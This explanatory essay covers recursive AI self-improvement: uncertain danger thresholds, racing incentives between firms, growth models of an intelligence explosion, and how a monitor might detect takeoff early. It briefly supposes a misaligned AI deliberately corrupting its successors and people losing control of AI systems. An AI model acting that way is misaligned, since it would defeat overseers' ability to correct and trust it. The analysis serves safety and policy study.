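# Racing towards an unknown threshold: how uncertainty about where dangerous AI self-improvement begins affects caution, launches and regulation

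## What it means for the danger threshold to be unknown

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. AI companies already practise a partial form of it. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By the same figures, AI did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising that work only in broad terms. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that AI capabilities could start to grow far too fast for society to keep up, and that people could lose control of the systems. If these dangers begin at a particular level of capability, nobody knows what that level is.

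Two companies might each have a model that helps with their research. Each can always go a step further by giving the model a larger share of the work, training the next version, and giving that version still more. Every step so far has improved the company's products and helped it get ahead of the other. One of the later steps may be irreversible, and it may look much like the others beforehand. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) expects full automation to mean crossing "a Rubicon into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". How far each company should hold back depends on exactly what it does not know, and "we don't know where the danger starts" can mean several different things.

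Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, according to a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a still better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wanted such a machine built soon, and the essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on it.

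The argument leaves open where the feedback starts. It could start with a machine that beats people only at AI research, rather than at everything, and perhaps with a weaker one if people fill the gaps. The improvements may also stop, because each better design may be harder to find than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to cover everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and gains that fizzle out as well as gains that explode.

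A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) measures it from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which feedback speeds up progress so sharply that years of advances arrive within months. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the "singularity" as the hypothesised end state.

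### Three thresholds with one name

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) takes the metaphor to mean that a system capable of autonomous self-improvement has been achieved. But achieving such a system is different from passing a point of no return, and either could happen without the other.

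Growth models supply an explosion condition. Research speeds itself up if each improvement in AI adds more research power than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes away. Chan and colleagues write this as r > 1, where r measures the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) states a wider version that also counts the extra research money that higher output brings in. The condition describes the feedback, which no capability test can measure directly. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. In September 2026, more than a year after Altman's announcement, they also judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the point that would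 trigger an explosion.

The danger threshold is the level of capability or autonomy beyond which self-improvement leads to catastrophe unless safeguards are ready. It could lie well before any explosion. Ord warns that capabilities may outrun safety research and that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and neither danger requires explosive growth. Conversely, an explosion that soon hit a ceiling might do little harm. The threshold can also move as safeguards improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), the safe level of capability rises over time, and firms are in danger only when the most advanced of them has exceeded it.

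A policy threshold is a line that people write into a company framework, law or treaty, and crossing it triggers duties. People choose where the line goes, so its location can be public. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) points out that starting recursive self-improvement may involve no sharp decision, and that people could create one by defining a red line. That would be useful, but it would not change where the danger begins.

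### What exactly is unknown

Threshold uncertainty is easiest to reason about when the range of possible thresholds is known. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Mattias Polborn (2025) uses x for how far a developer loosens its restraint on a technology, which for AI means how much the system may do independently. A higher x gives a stronger technology and more risk, and catastrophe occurs if x reaches an unknown critical level. F(x) is the probability that this level lies at or below x, and therefore the probability of catastrophe for a developer who goes as far as x.

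The hazard rate is the chance that the next small step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step has. It equals F′(x)/(1 − F(x)), where F′(x) is the rate at which F rises at x. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Then F(x) = (x − 100)/100 within that range, and the hazard rate is 1/(200 − x). In the last column below, the only change is a 50% chance that there is no threshold.

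| Level reached without catastrophe | F(x) | Chance that the next one-point step crosses | The same chance, if there may be no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% | 0.67% |
| 190 | 90% | 10% | 0.91% |

At the outset, every one-point step had the same 1% chance of containing the threshold. Each safe step rules out one possible location, so the next step is more likely to cross the threshold. Larger steps are riskier, and a jump from 150 to 180 has a 60% chance of crossing.

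In the last column the hazard barely rises, because each safe step is also evidence that no threshold exists. By 190 the probability of no threshold has risen from 50% to about 91%. Polborn's model also allows for this possibility. Polborn's example is nuclear weapons, where even explosions larger than the first never set off the chain reaction in the atmosphere that some physicists had feared. So a safe record can be a reason for more caution or for less, depending on what a developer believed about F before starting.

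There may be no justification for choosing any particular probability distribution F for the threshold. Economists use the terms ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty when there is no agreed range and no agreed set of odds. Polborn's example is the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of catastrophe had been above roughly three in a million. It was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". Any single simulation either ignites the atmosphere or does not, so the real risk was that the physicists had picked the wrong model. Bomb designers sometimes did, as when an early hydrogen bomb yielded two and a half times what they had calculated because they had assumed that one isotope in the fuel was nearly inert.

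The range from 100 to 200 is an aid to thought in the same way, and the ambiguity is probably greater for AI because there is no agreed scale for the numbers. Ambiguity also complicates the choice of policy. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) distinguishes two channels through which aversion to ambiguity changes climate policy. One is the policy's effect on the probability of tipping, and the other is how much the policy's results differ before and after tipping.

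A threshold is hidden if nobody notices when it is crossed. *Watch Your Step* (2014), by the same two economists, models a policymaker who learns where a climate threshold lies by watching how the system responds in each period. This requires a visible response. Without one, a developer cannot use the hazard rate in the table, because that rate assumes no earlier step has crossed the threshold and the developer cannot tell whether this is still true. At 150, with no news either way, there is a 50% chance that the threshold has already been crossed, and the next step adds only one percentage point. The added risk looks small because the damage may already be done.

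Self-improving AI could well be like this. Chan and colleagues concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect one "is tricky", and the companies hold most of the relevant data. They add that once an explosion begins, it may become too late to act.

Impact uncertainty is ignorance about how bad crossing the threshold would be, and it could remain even if someone knew exactly where the threshold lies. Conitzer describes a working group at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, which tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The proposals ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, still mostly confined to computers.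 Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose concepts people could not grasp at all.

Companies may also not know how far their rivals have got, or whether a rival that promised to stop has stopped. This uncertainty would remain even if the threshold's location were common knowledge. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), for example, when disaster risk is high and firms observe each other poorly, their contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the other to quit.

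### One threshold, two companies

When both companies must choose, their choices form what game theory calls an equilibrium if neither company could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for either company.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by being less careful whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone be careful. The only equilibrium is for everyone to be careless, and promises to be careful do not help unless something enforces them.

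In a coordination game, each player wants to be careful if the others are. Everyone being careful is then an equilibrium, but everyone being reckless can be one too. Which one the players end up in depends on what they expect each other to do.

Conitzer uses a simple numerical example to show how the same technology can produce either game. Starting recursive self-improvement brings a benefit of 1 to the company that starts it and an expected damage of r to each of the two companies. If the damages add up and r is 0.75, a company is 0.25 better off starting than abstaining, whatever the other does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because both companies start and each ends at −0.5, although each would have had 0 if both had abstained.

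Now let r be 1.5 and suppose that two attempts are no more dangerous than one. If the rival abstains, starting leaves a company 0.5 worse off. If the rival has already started, the damage will come anyway, but joining in brings the benefit, so the company's payoff is −0.5 instead of −1.5. Conitzer compares this coordination game to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but once one neighbour does, the other has no reason to go without.

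A shared danger threshold resembles the duplex. The threshold is the same for everyone, so in Polborn's model the probability of catastrophe depends only on the least restrained player.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

There may be no danger threshold, though all of this depends on one. Risk might instead rise gradually with capability, and nobody has direct evidence that it would jump at a particular level. Chan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond.

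The case for restraint does not depend on a sharp threshold, though. In Gan's model, the danger grows smoothly with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. Three racing companies still complete the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing and about 4% under the rule. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the sizes of these differences mean little. Their direction matters more, and it comes from the companies' incentives, since each gets the whole advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh combine a threshold with gradual growth, assuming no risk below the safe level and a risk above it that grows with the distance.

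A fixed threshold in an unknown place and a small chance of accident at each step are hard to tell apart for a single developer that only ever increases capability, because both reduce to a hazard rate. They differ when the developer stops. If there is a fixed threshold and the developer hasn't crossed it, staying at the same capability is safe indefinitely. Gan instead separates a step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model, from a state hazard, which comes from every month of having a model of a given capability in use. A pause ends the step hazard, but the state hazard continues and declines only as safety research catches up.

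The two views also differ on what happens when a second company follows. If the first company passes 150 safely and the danger is a fixed line, the second can pass 150 safely too, given equally good safeguards. If each attempt carries a fresh chance of accident, the second company's attempt adds to the total risk. That brings the situation closer to the version of Conitzer's game in which damages add up, which is a prisoner's dilemma at moderate levels of risk. So whether the danger is a cliff or a slope affects whether rivals can expect each other to stay careful on their own or will need someone to enforce it.

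A gradual rise in danger is also less reassuring if capability jumps a lot between releases. Ord expects self-improvement to allow larger jumps, which would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. A company whose models go from manageable to disastrous in a single release is in much the same position as one that has crossed a sharp threshold.

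## Where models of takeoff place a threshold

Growth models of takeoff have a sharp threshold between two kinds of feedback, rather than between two levels of capability. Each improvement in AI either makes the next one come sooner or takes longer than the last. Most recent models start from an equation the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which the growth rate of technology falls unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

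### The growth equation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the form that Chan and colleagues use:

Ȧ = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which modellers often measure by how much research it can do with a given amount of computing power. Ȧ is how fast A is rising. E is effective research effort, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, weighted by productivity.

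The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up improvement. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant research staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

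Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. As long as people do the research, E doesn't depend on A, and the growth rate falls unless the company keeps hiring. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that does twice as much work per chip is as good as twice as many researchers, so E equals A times a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the explosion condition r > 1, with r = λ/β.

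Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. With these estimates, doubling A makes ideas harder to find, which alone would halve the growth rate. But it also doubles the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2.6. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 24% less time. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. On a graph, A would climb towards a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. According to Li and colleagues, the paper treats this as the point where the equation breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress.

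Chan and colleagues care about the part of the curve before the asymptote. They estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, according to 董静 (Dong Jing) (2026) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for a Chinese news site. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. The equation gives a similar figure, 17 months in the example above, because the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine tenths of the time to the asymptote.

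In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, compared the explosion condition to a nuclear reactor. A chain reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if the average is even slightly above one. The comparison explains why a small change in a ratio could turn fading progress into accelerating progress. It is less helpful on timing, because physicists can measure a reactor's ratio precisely and adjust it with control rods.

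### How well anyone knows r

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026 through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who are also authors, had both worked on earlier models of a software-driven explosion, so the paper isn't an independent check on those models.

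The central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, come from historical data on AI software and research effort. If effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must have exactly cancelled the growth in effort, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. A field whose software doubled every year while its research effort doubled every two years would have an r of 2.

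However, steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β, and their separate values are harder to estimate. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the research staff more than doubles the results, but in Jones's theory, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the explosion condition would still hold, but takeoff would be slower because each doubling would raise the growth rate by 21% instead of 31%.

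The data also have problems. According to Li and colleagues, the modelling in the September paper builds on estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). For language models, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers on language processing. This misses work in other parts of AI that language models later benefited from. Undercounting effort makes the estimate of r too high, at least if the uncounted effort was growing faster than the counted effort.

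The more serious problem is computing power. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and a company can't copy chips the way it can copy AI researchers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by Davidson, treats this as the best objection to a software explosion. A rough calculation in an automated summary of Ho and Whitfill's post assumes that research effort depends on compute to the power of two thirds and on labour to the power of one third. If the supply of chips is fixed, only labour can grow, which cuts the effective value of r to about a third of its original value and puts it below 1. The same cut would reduce Chan and colleagues' figure of 1.39 to about 0.46.

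This result depends heavily on how well thought can replace experiments. If enough AI researchers could work out in advance which experiments are worth running, compute would matter less as their number grew, and the condition would return to r > 1. If every discovery needs a certain amount of testing, the supply of chips limits effective effort, and AI labour beyond some point adds nothing. The two-thirds formula lies between these cases. Past data offer little help in choosing among them, because no company has multiplied its research labour a thousandfold while keeping the same chips. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, including one that would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how much the amount matters.

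*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI capability from efficiency, which the single variable A combines. More capable AI can take over a larger share of research tasks. More efficient AI can use the same compute to do more of the tasks it has already taken over. In Tadepalli's model, a software-driven explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Capability has probably been improving fast enough, but efficiency progress is close to the required rate and could fall on either side. When the uncertain quantities are drawn at random, an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs.

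The 49% assumes that the model's structure is correct, so it is not a forecast in the usual sense. Still, it is a fair summary of the evidence. Several groups using different equations and data have reached results on both sides of the condition, often so close to it that a modest correction to one input would move a result to the other side.

Even if we knew that r exceeds 1, we still wouldn't know when the explosion would come. Li and colleagues model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times, and more often as AI improves, instead of as a smooth curve. The randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but it makes the date uncertain. Suppose the software initially improves at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. In 90% of cases, the asymptote comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months if each idea improves the software by 1%, and after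 9.7 to 31.9 months if each idea doubles it. If r might be only barely above 1, the average wait is infinite, because a small share of cases take an enormously long time. Li and colleagues offer these results as illustrations, and nobody knows how large a typical "idea" in AI research is.

### Acceleration without an asymptote

In the standard equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it heads for a vertical asymptote. Ord argued in August 2026 that this follows from the choice of equation. Modellers assume that Ȧ depends on A raised to some power, and other assumptions give a kind of growth in between. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for that power, which is 1 + λ − β. With Chan and colleagues' estimates it comes to 1.39 as well, only because β happens to be so close to 1.)

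Suppose Ȧ = f(A) for some positive function f. A small increase dA takes time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach a given level is the integral of 1/f(A) up to that level. A has a vertical asymptote only if this integral stays bounded as the level rises. It does for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A log A, the integral grows like log log A, which rises extremely slowly but without limit. A then grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date.

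Such an equation could arise in practice. Ord imagines A as the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes a little more productive as the population grows because there are more colleagues to learn from. If this benefit rises with the logarithm of their number, A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

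The table compares three kinds of growth that start at the same rate. Each number is the factor by which A has grown. The factors depend on the starting value of A, which here is 2.72, so that log A is 1.

| Time | Exponential (f = A) | Ord's case (f = A log A) | Power of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 595 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 72,000 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | asymptote passed at 2.56 |

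The curve with no asymptote is ahead for nearly the whole comparison, so its lack of an asymptote is little comfort to anyone who has to respond within the first few periods.

Ord's second argument makes this in-between growth much more likely. Self-improvement goes in rounds, because each AI system has to design, train and test the next one before that one can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any year. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains per round become. An asymptote therefore requires rounds that get shorter quickly enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, continuing in that way, add up to an unlimited time, so there is no asymptote. Rounds that keep halving, from 1 year to 1/2, 1/4 and so on, add up to two years, and then even a constant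 gain per round is enough to produce an asymptote.

The second pattern goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 considered AI researchers that keep doubling the speed of computers. If they run on the computers they improve, each doubling halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, speed in this model becomes infinite after four. Chip factories don't speed up this way. Ord points out that some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but they can improve only a small part of the system. Better pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades.

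Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a constant delay between an improvement and its effect on research. In their equation, any delay removes the asymptote. With r at 1.39, the cumulative number of doublings eventually grows by about 39% over each delay period. Progress is therefore much slower with a three-month delay than with a one-month delay, so generation time matters even when r is the same.

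Ord expects growth to speed up while generation times fall towards those of machines, then to stay exponential at a much faster rate, and finally to flatten as the technology nears its limits. Those limits could be low, because good data for some skills may run out or neural networks may be a poor design that no amount of tuning can fix. A growth curve with an asymptote can also suddenly stop fitting. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data and dated the asymptote to Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues observed that the population was still finite.

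Chan and colleagues expect their equation to fail before the asymptote, so Ord's argument doesn't refute their warning, but it does undermine any attempt to predict a deadline from the curve. It also makes generation time worth knowing, and Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report it, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

### Milestones and partial automation

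All of this assumes that AI has fully automated research. Companies have automated only part of it, so r describes a situation that doesn't exist yet.

To extend the equation to the cases in between, suppose that total effort is the sum of human and AI effort, and that the number of people is constant. Improving AI by 1% then raises total effort by less than 1%, in proportion to AI's share of that effort. Progress starts to accelerate when that share exceeds 1/r.

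| r under full automation | Share of effective effort from AI at which progress starts to accelerate |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% |
| 1.39 | 72% |
| 1.2 | 83% |
| 1 or less | never |

This threshold is sharp in the mathematics, but nobody would notice anything dramatic at the crossing. The growth rate falls beforehand, because ideas are getting harder to find, and rises afterwards, so progress is slowest just as the feedback becomes strong enough to accelerate it. In practice, companies keep adding staff and chips, which would hide even this dip. The 72% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of 26% for AI's part in its research, because a share of tasks isn't a share of effective effort.

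Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, which Lermen (2026) lists among the calibrated models of takeoff, measures takeoff as the time from AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. In the model, AI takes over tasks a few at a time as the computing power behind it grows, so the feedback doesn't switch on at any one moment. The main result is therefore how long takeoff lasts, not where a threshold lies.

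Eth and Davidson's work on a software intelligence explosion starts later, with AI systems that can do all of AI research and development by themselves. This starting point is definite only because they chose to begin the model there. The model leaves out the earlier period, when people might still be able to see the explosion coming and prepare. Ord reports that Eth and Davidson also considered AI that shortens its own training, the kind of improvement an asymptote would need, though they didn't suggest that the shortening could continue indefinitely.

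The AI Futures Model, by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, includes a stage called the automated coder, an AI that can take over all the programming at a leading AI company. Later stages require AI to match and then surpass the best researchers at choosing which experiments to run. The automated coder is a clear milestone that a company could test for, but in the model, runaway growth need not begin there. Research can still be slow after that if people choose experiments badly or if the chips are already in use.

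Bottlenecks can make gradual automation speed up research suddenly, as if it had crossed a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the speed-up from AI as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow research down. In the extreme case, tasks must be done one after another, and each takes people the same time. If AI does half of them instantly, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. In that case, a company could automate for years with modest results before seeing a sudden change. If tasks are easier to rearrange, the gains come earlier and more evenly.

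In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in September that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the result. Chan and colleagues don't think an explosion has begun either, so they and Naam disagree mostly about what will happen when automation goes further.

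Another post on the same blog, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), describes a model from which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This means that β is above 0, which doesn't by itself count against an explosion. Chan and colleagues put β at 1.01 and still get an r above 1. An explosion depends on whether extra effort more than makes up for the difficulty, and the evidence on that is changing. The same post quotes METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as guessing that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

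### Why r does not locate the danger

The explosion condition contains no term for what the AI can do to people or for how good the safeguards are, so meeting it doesn't necessarily mean the AI is dangerous. Similarly, a reactor's chain reaction can grow every time its operators start it up without anything melting, because melting depends on the heat and the cooling.

The condition could hold long before any danger, for instance if growth soon hit a ceiling. A is mostly efficiency, so a rise in A can mean only that there are more AI researchers, no cleverer than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion, and doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current systems good at tasks where nobody can reliably score the results.

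The danger could also come without r ever exceeding 1. Chan and colleagues note that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Suppose effective effort suddenly rises a thousandfold, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, so that r is only 0.5. Growth would slow over time, but it would start out 32 times as fast as before. If software had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would improve a hundredfold in under four months instead of two and a half years, and would then still be improving about three times as fast as before the jump. These numbers ignore the shortage of chips and are only an example. But a government that relied on evidence that r is below 1 could be badly unprepared for those four months. Ord makes a similar point about a constant tenfold speed-up, which would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year without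 an explosion.

Li and colleagues come closest to including safeguards in a model of takeoff. In one of their models, a company moves a growing share of its research effort from capability to oversight as its AI improves. With the central estimates, the explosion stops if the share left for capability falls in proportion to A^(−0.28) or faster. The company would have to move nearly half of its effort to oversight by the time A had risen tenfold, and 72% by a hundredfold rise.

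Diverting effort to oversight may not be enough even when it prevents the explosion. In a further example with different numbers, capability grows at a steady exponential rate instead, but oversight research has poorer returns to effort and its problems get harder more quickly. The ratio of oversight to capability therefore falls towards zero, although nearly all of the company's effort eventually goes into oversight. If the danger threshold lies wherever that ratio becomes too low, the company crosses it without ever meeting the explosion condition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating the ratio as a measure of safety is an assumption. They recommend measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget, since a company could spend generously on oversight and still see it fall behind capability.

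## How early a self-improvement takeoff could be detected

At first, an accelerating takeoff looks much like steady progress, because a few quick improvements in a row could also be luck. In October 2026 Li and colleagues worked out how long a monitor would need to tell the two apart. In their model, ideas arrive at random, and the average wait for the next idea gets shorter as A, the quality of the software, rises. The size of this effect depends on λ − β, the difference between the two exponents in the growth equation, which is 0.39 using Chan and colleagues' estimates.

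### A date that stays blurred

As the asymptote approaches, the range of its likely dates narrows in calendar time but not in proportion to the time left, because the process after each idea is a sped-up copy of the whole. If each idea doubles A, for example, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current doubling time, and in 90% of cases it is between 2.1 and 7.1 times the doubling time. The asymptote is therefore probably two to seven months away when a doubling takes a month, and two to seven weeks away when a doubling takes a week.

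This makes slow preparations risky. For a 95% chance of being ready before the asymptote, a response that takes a year must start while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a developer in that position would already have missed that point on the first day of full automation. Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. Even that may leave too little time, since in this model any level of capability, including a dangerous one, is reached before the asymptote.

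### Telling acceleration from luck

The paper's detection test favours the monitor as much as possible. The monitor sees every idea as it arrives and knows that either ideas keep arriving at the starting rate or each idea raises the rate by a known percentage. After a fixed number of ideas, n, the monitor decides once which is true, aiming for at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

Let ℓ be the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. When ℓ is small, the number of ideas needed is approximately

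n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error, the point that cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution.

The power of two thirds comes from how slowly the evidence builds up. After k ideas, the logarithm of the accelerating rate exceeds that of the steady rate by kℓ, and the information in the next wait is roughly (kℓ)²/2. Over n ideas, this adds up to about ℓ²n³/6. For a given error, this total has to reach a fixed amount, so n must grow in proportion to 1/ℓ^(2/3). If each idea speeds up research by an eighth as much, the monitor needs four times as many ideas. About half of the evidence comes from the last fifth of the ideas.

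For ideas that each improve the software by 10%, ℓ is 0.39 × log 1.1, or 0.037. The first factor in the formula is 3.19 and the second is 8.98, so the monitor needs about 29 ideas. By then A has grown to nearly 16 times its starting value. In the smooth version of the model, with an initial growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, the asymptote comes after 16.65 months, and about 11 of them have passed. (The earlier example reached 19 months because there the first doubling itself took 4.5 months. Here the growth rate rises during the first doubling, which takes only 3.9.)

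The formula is an approximation. The paper's exact calculation gives 30 ideas and an average of 11.4 months. The table below shows the paper's results for four sizes of idea. The last column, derived from those results, compares the growth rate at the moment of decision with the rate at the start.

| Each idea multiplies A by | Ideas needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left (90% range) | Speed-up by then |
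|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 (9.36–10.82) | 1.7 times |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 (4.40–6.88) | 3 times |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 (0.85–2.80) | 11 times |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 (0.08–0.64) | 89 times |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the monitor can be fairly sure with more than half the time still ahead. If it consists of a few breakthroughs, research is already going more than ten times as fast by the time the statistics are conclusive, and the speed-up would be obvious without them. Li and colleagues offer these numbers, like their dates, only as illustrations, and nobody knows which row applies to AI research.

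Real monitors also face a harder task than this one. If the monitor doesn't know the steady rate in advance, the paper's calculations suggest it needs about 1.59 times as many ideas, though this is not proved. In the 10% example that would be about 46 ideas, leaving roughly three of the 16.65 months. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough. The test also assumes that the acceleration begins when the record does. A monitor that doesn't know when acceleration might begin, and checks again after every idea, needs a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

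Condensing the same record into an occasional benchmark score can't speed up detection, but a different kind of information could. For example, someone inside a company can ask researchers why an experiment went faster. The model doesn't estimate how much this would help.

### What the companies measure

No company publishes a dated list of its ideas, but some publish figures on how much of the work AI does, and these have risen quickly. The 26% figure for Anthropic comes from its R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any person involved. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and none at AL5.

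Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A larger problem is that the index counts tasks, and bottlenecks can keep research slow even when AI does most of them.

Counts of agent hours have the same weakness. By mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' running time for each human workday in its research organisation, but Li and colleagues decline to treat this as a measure of effective research effort. OpenAI reports that computing power had grown too and that people still had to steer the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that in August, the agents that staff work with interactively worked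 six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention now limits the work, so six agent hours per employee hour can't mean a sixfold increase in research.

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve is more informative. METR attempted this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to staff, training data, computing budgets and results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own combined benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of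 1.5 to 2.8.

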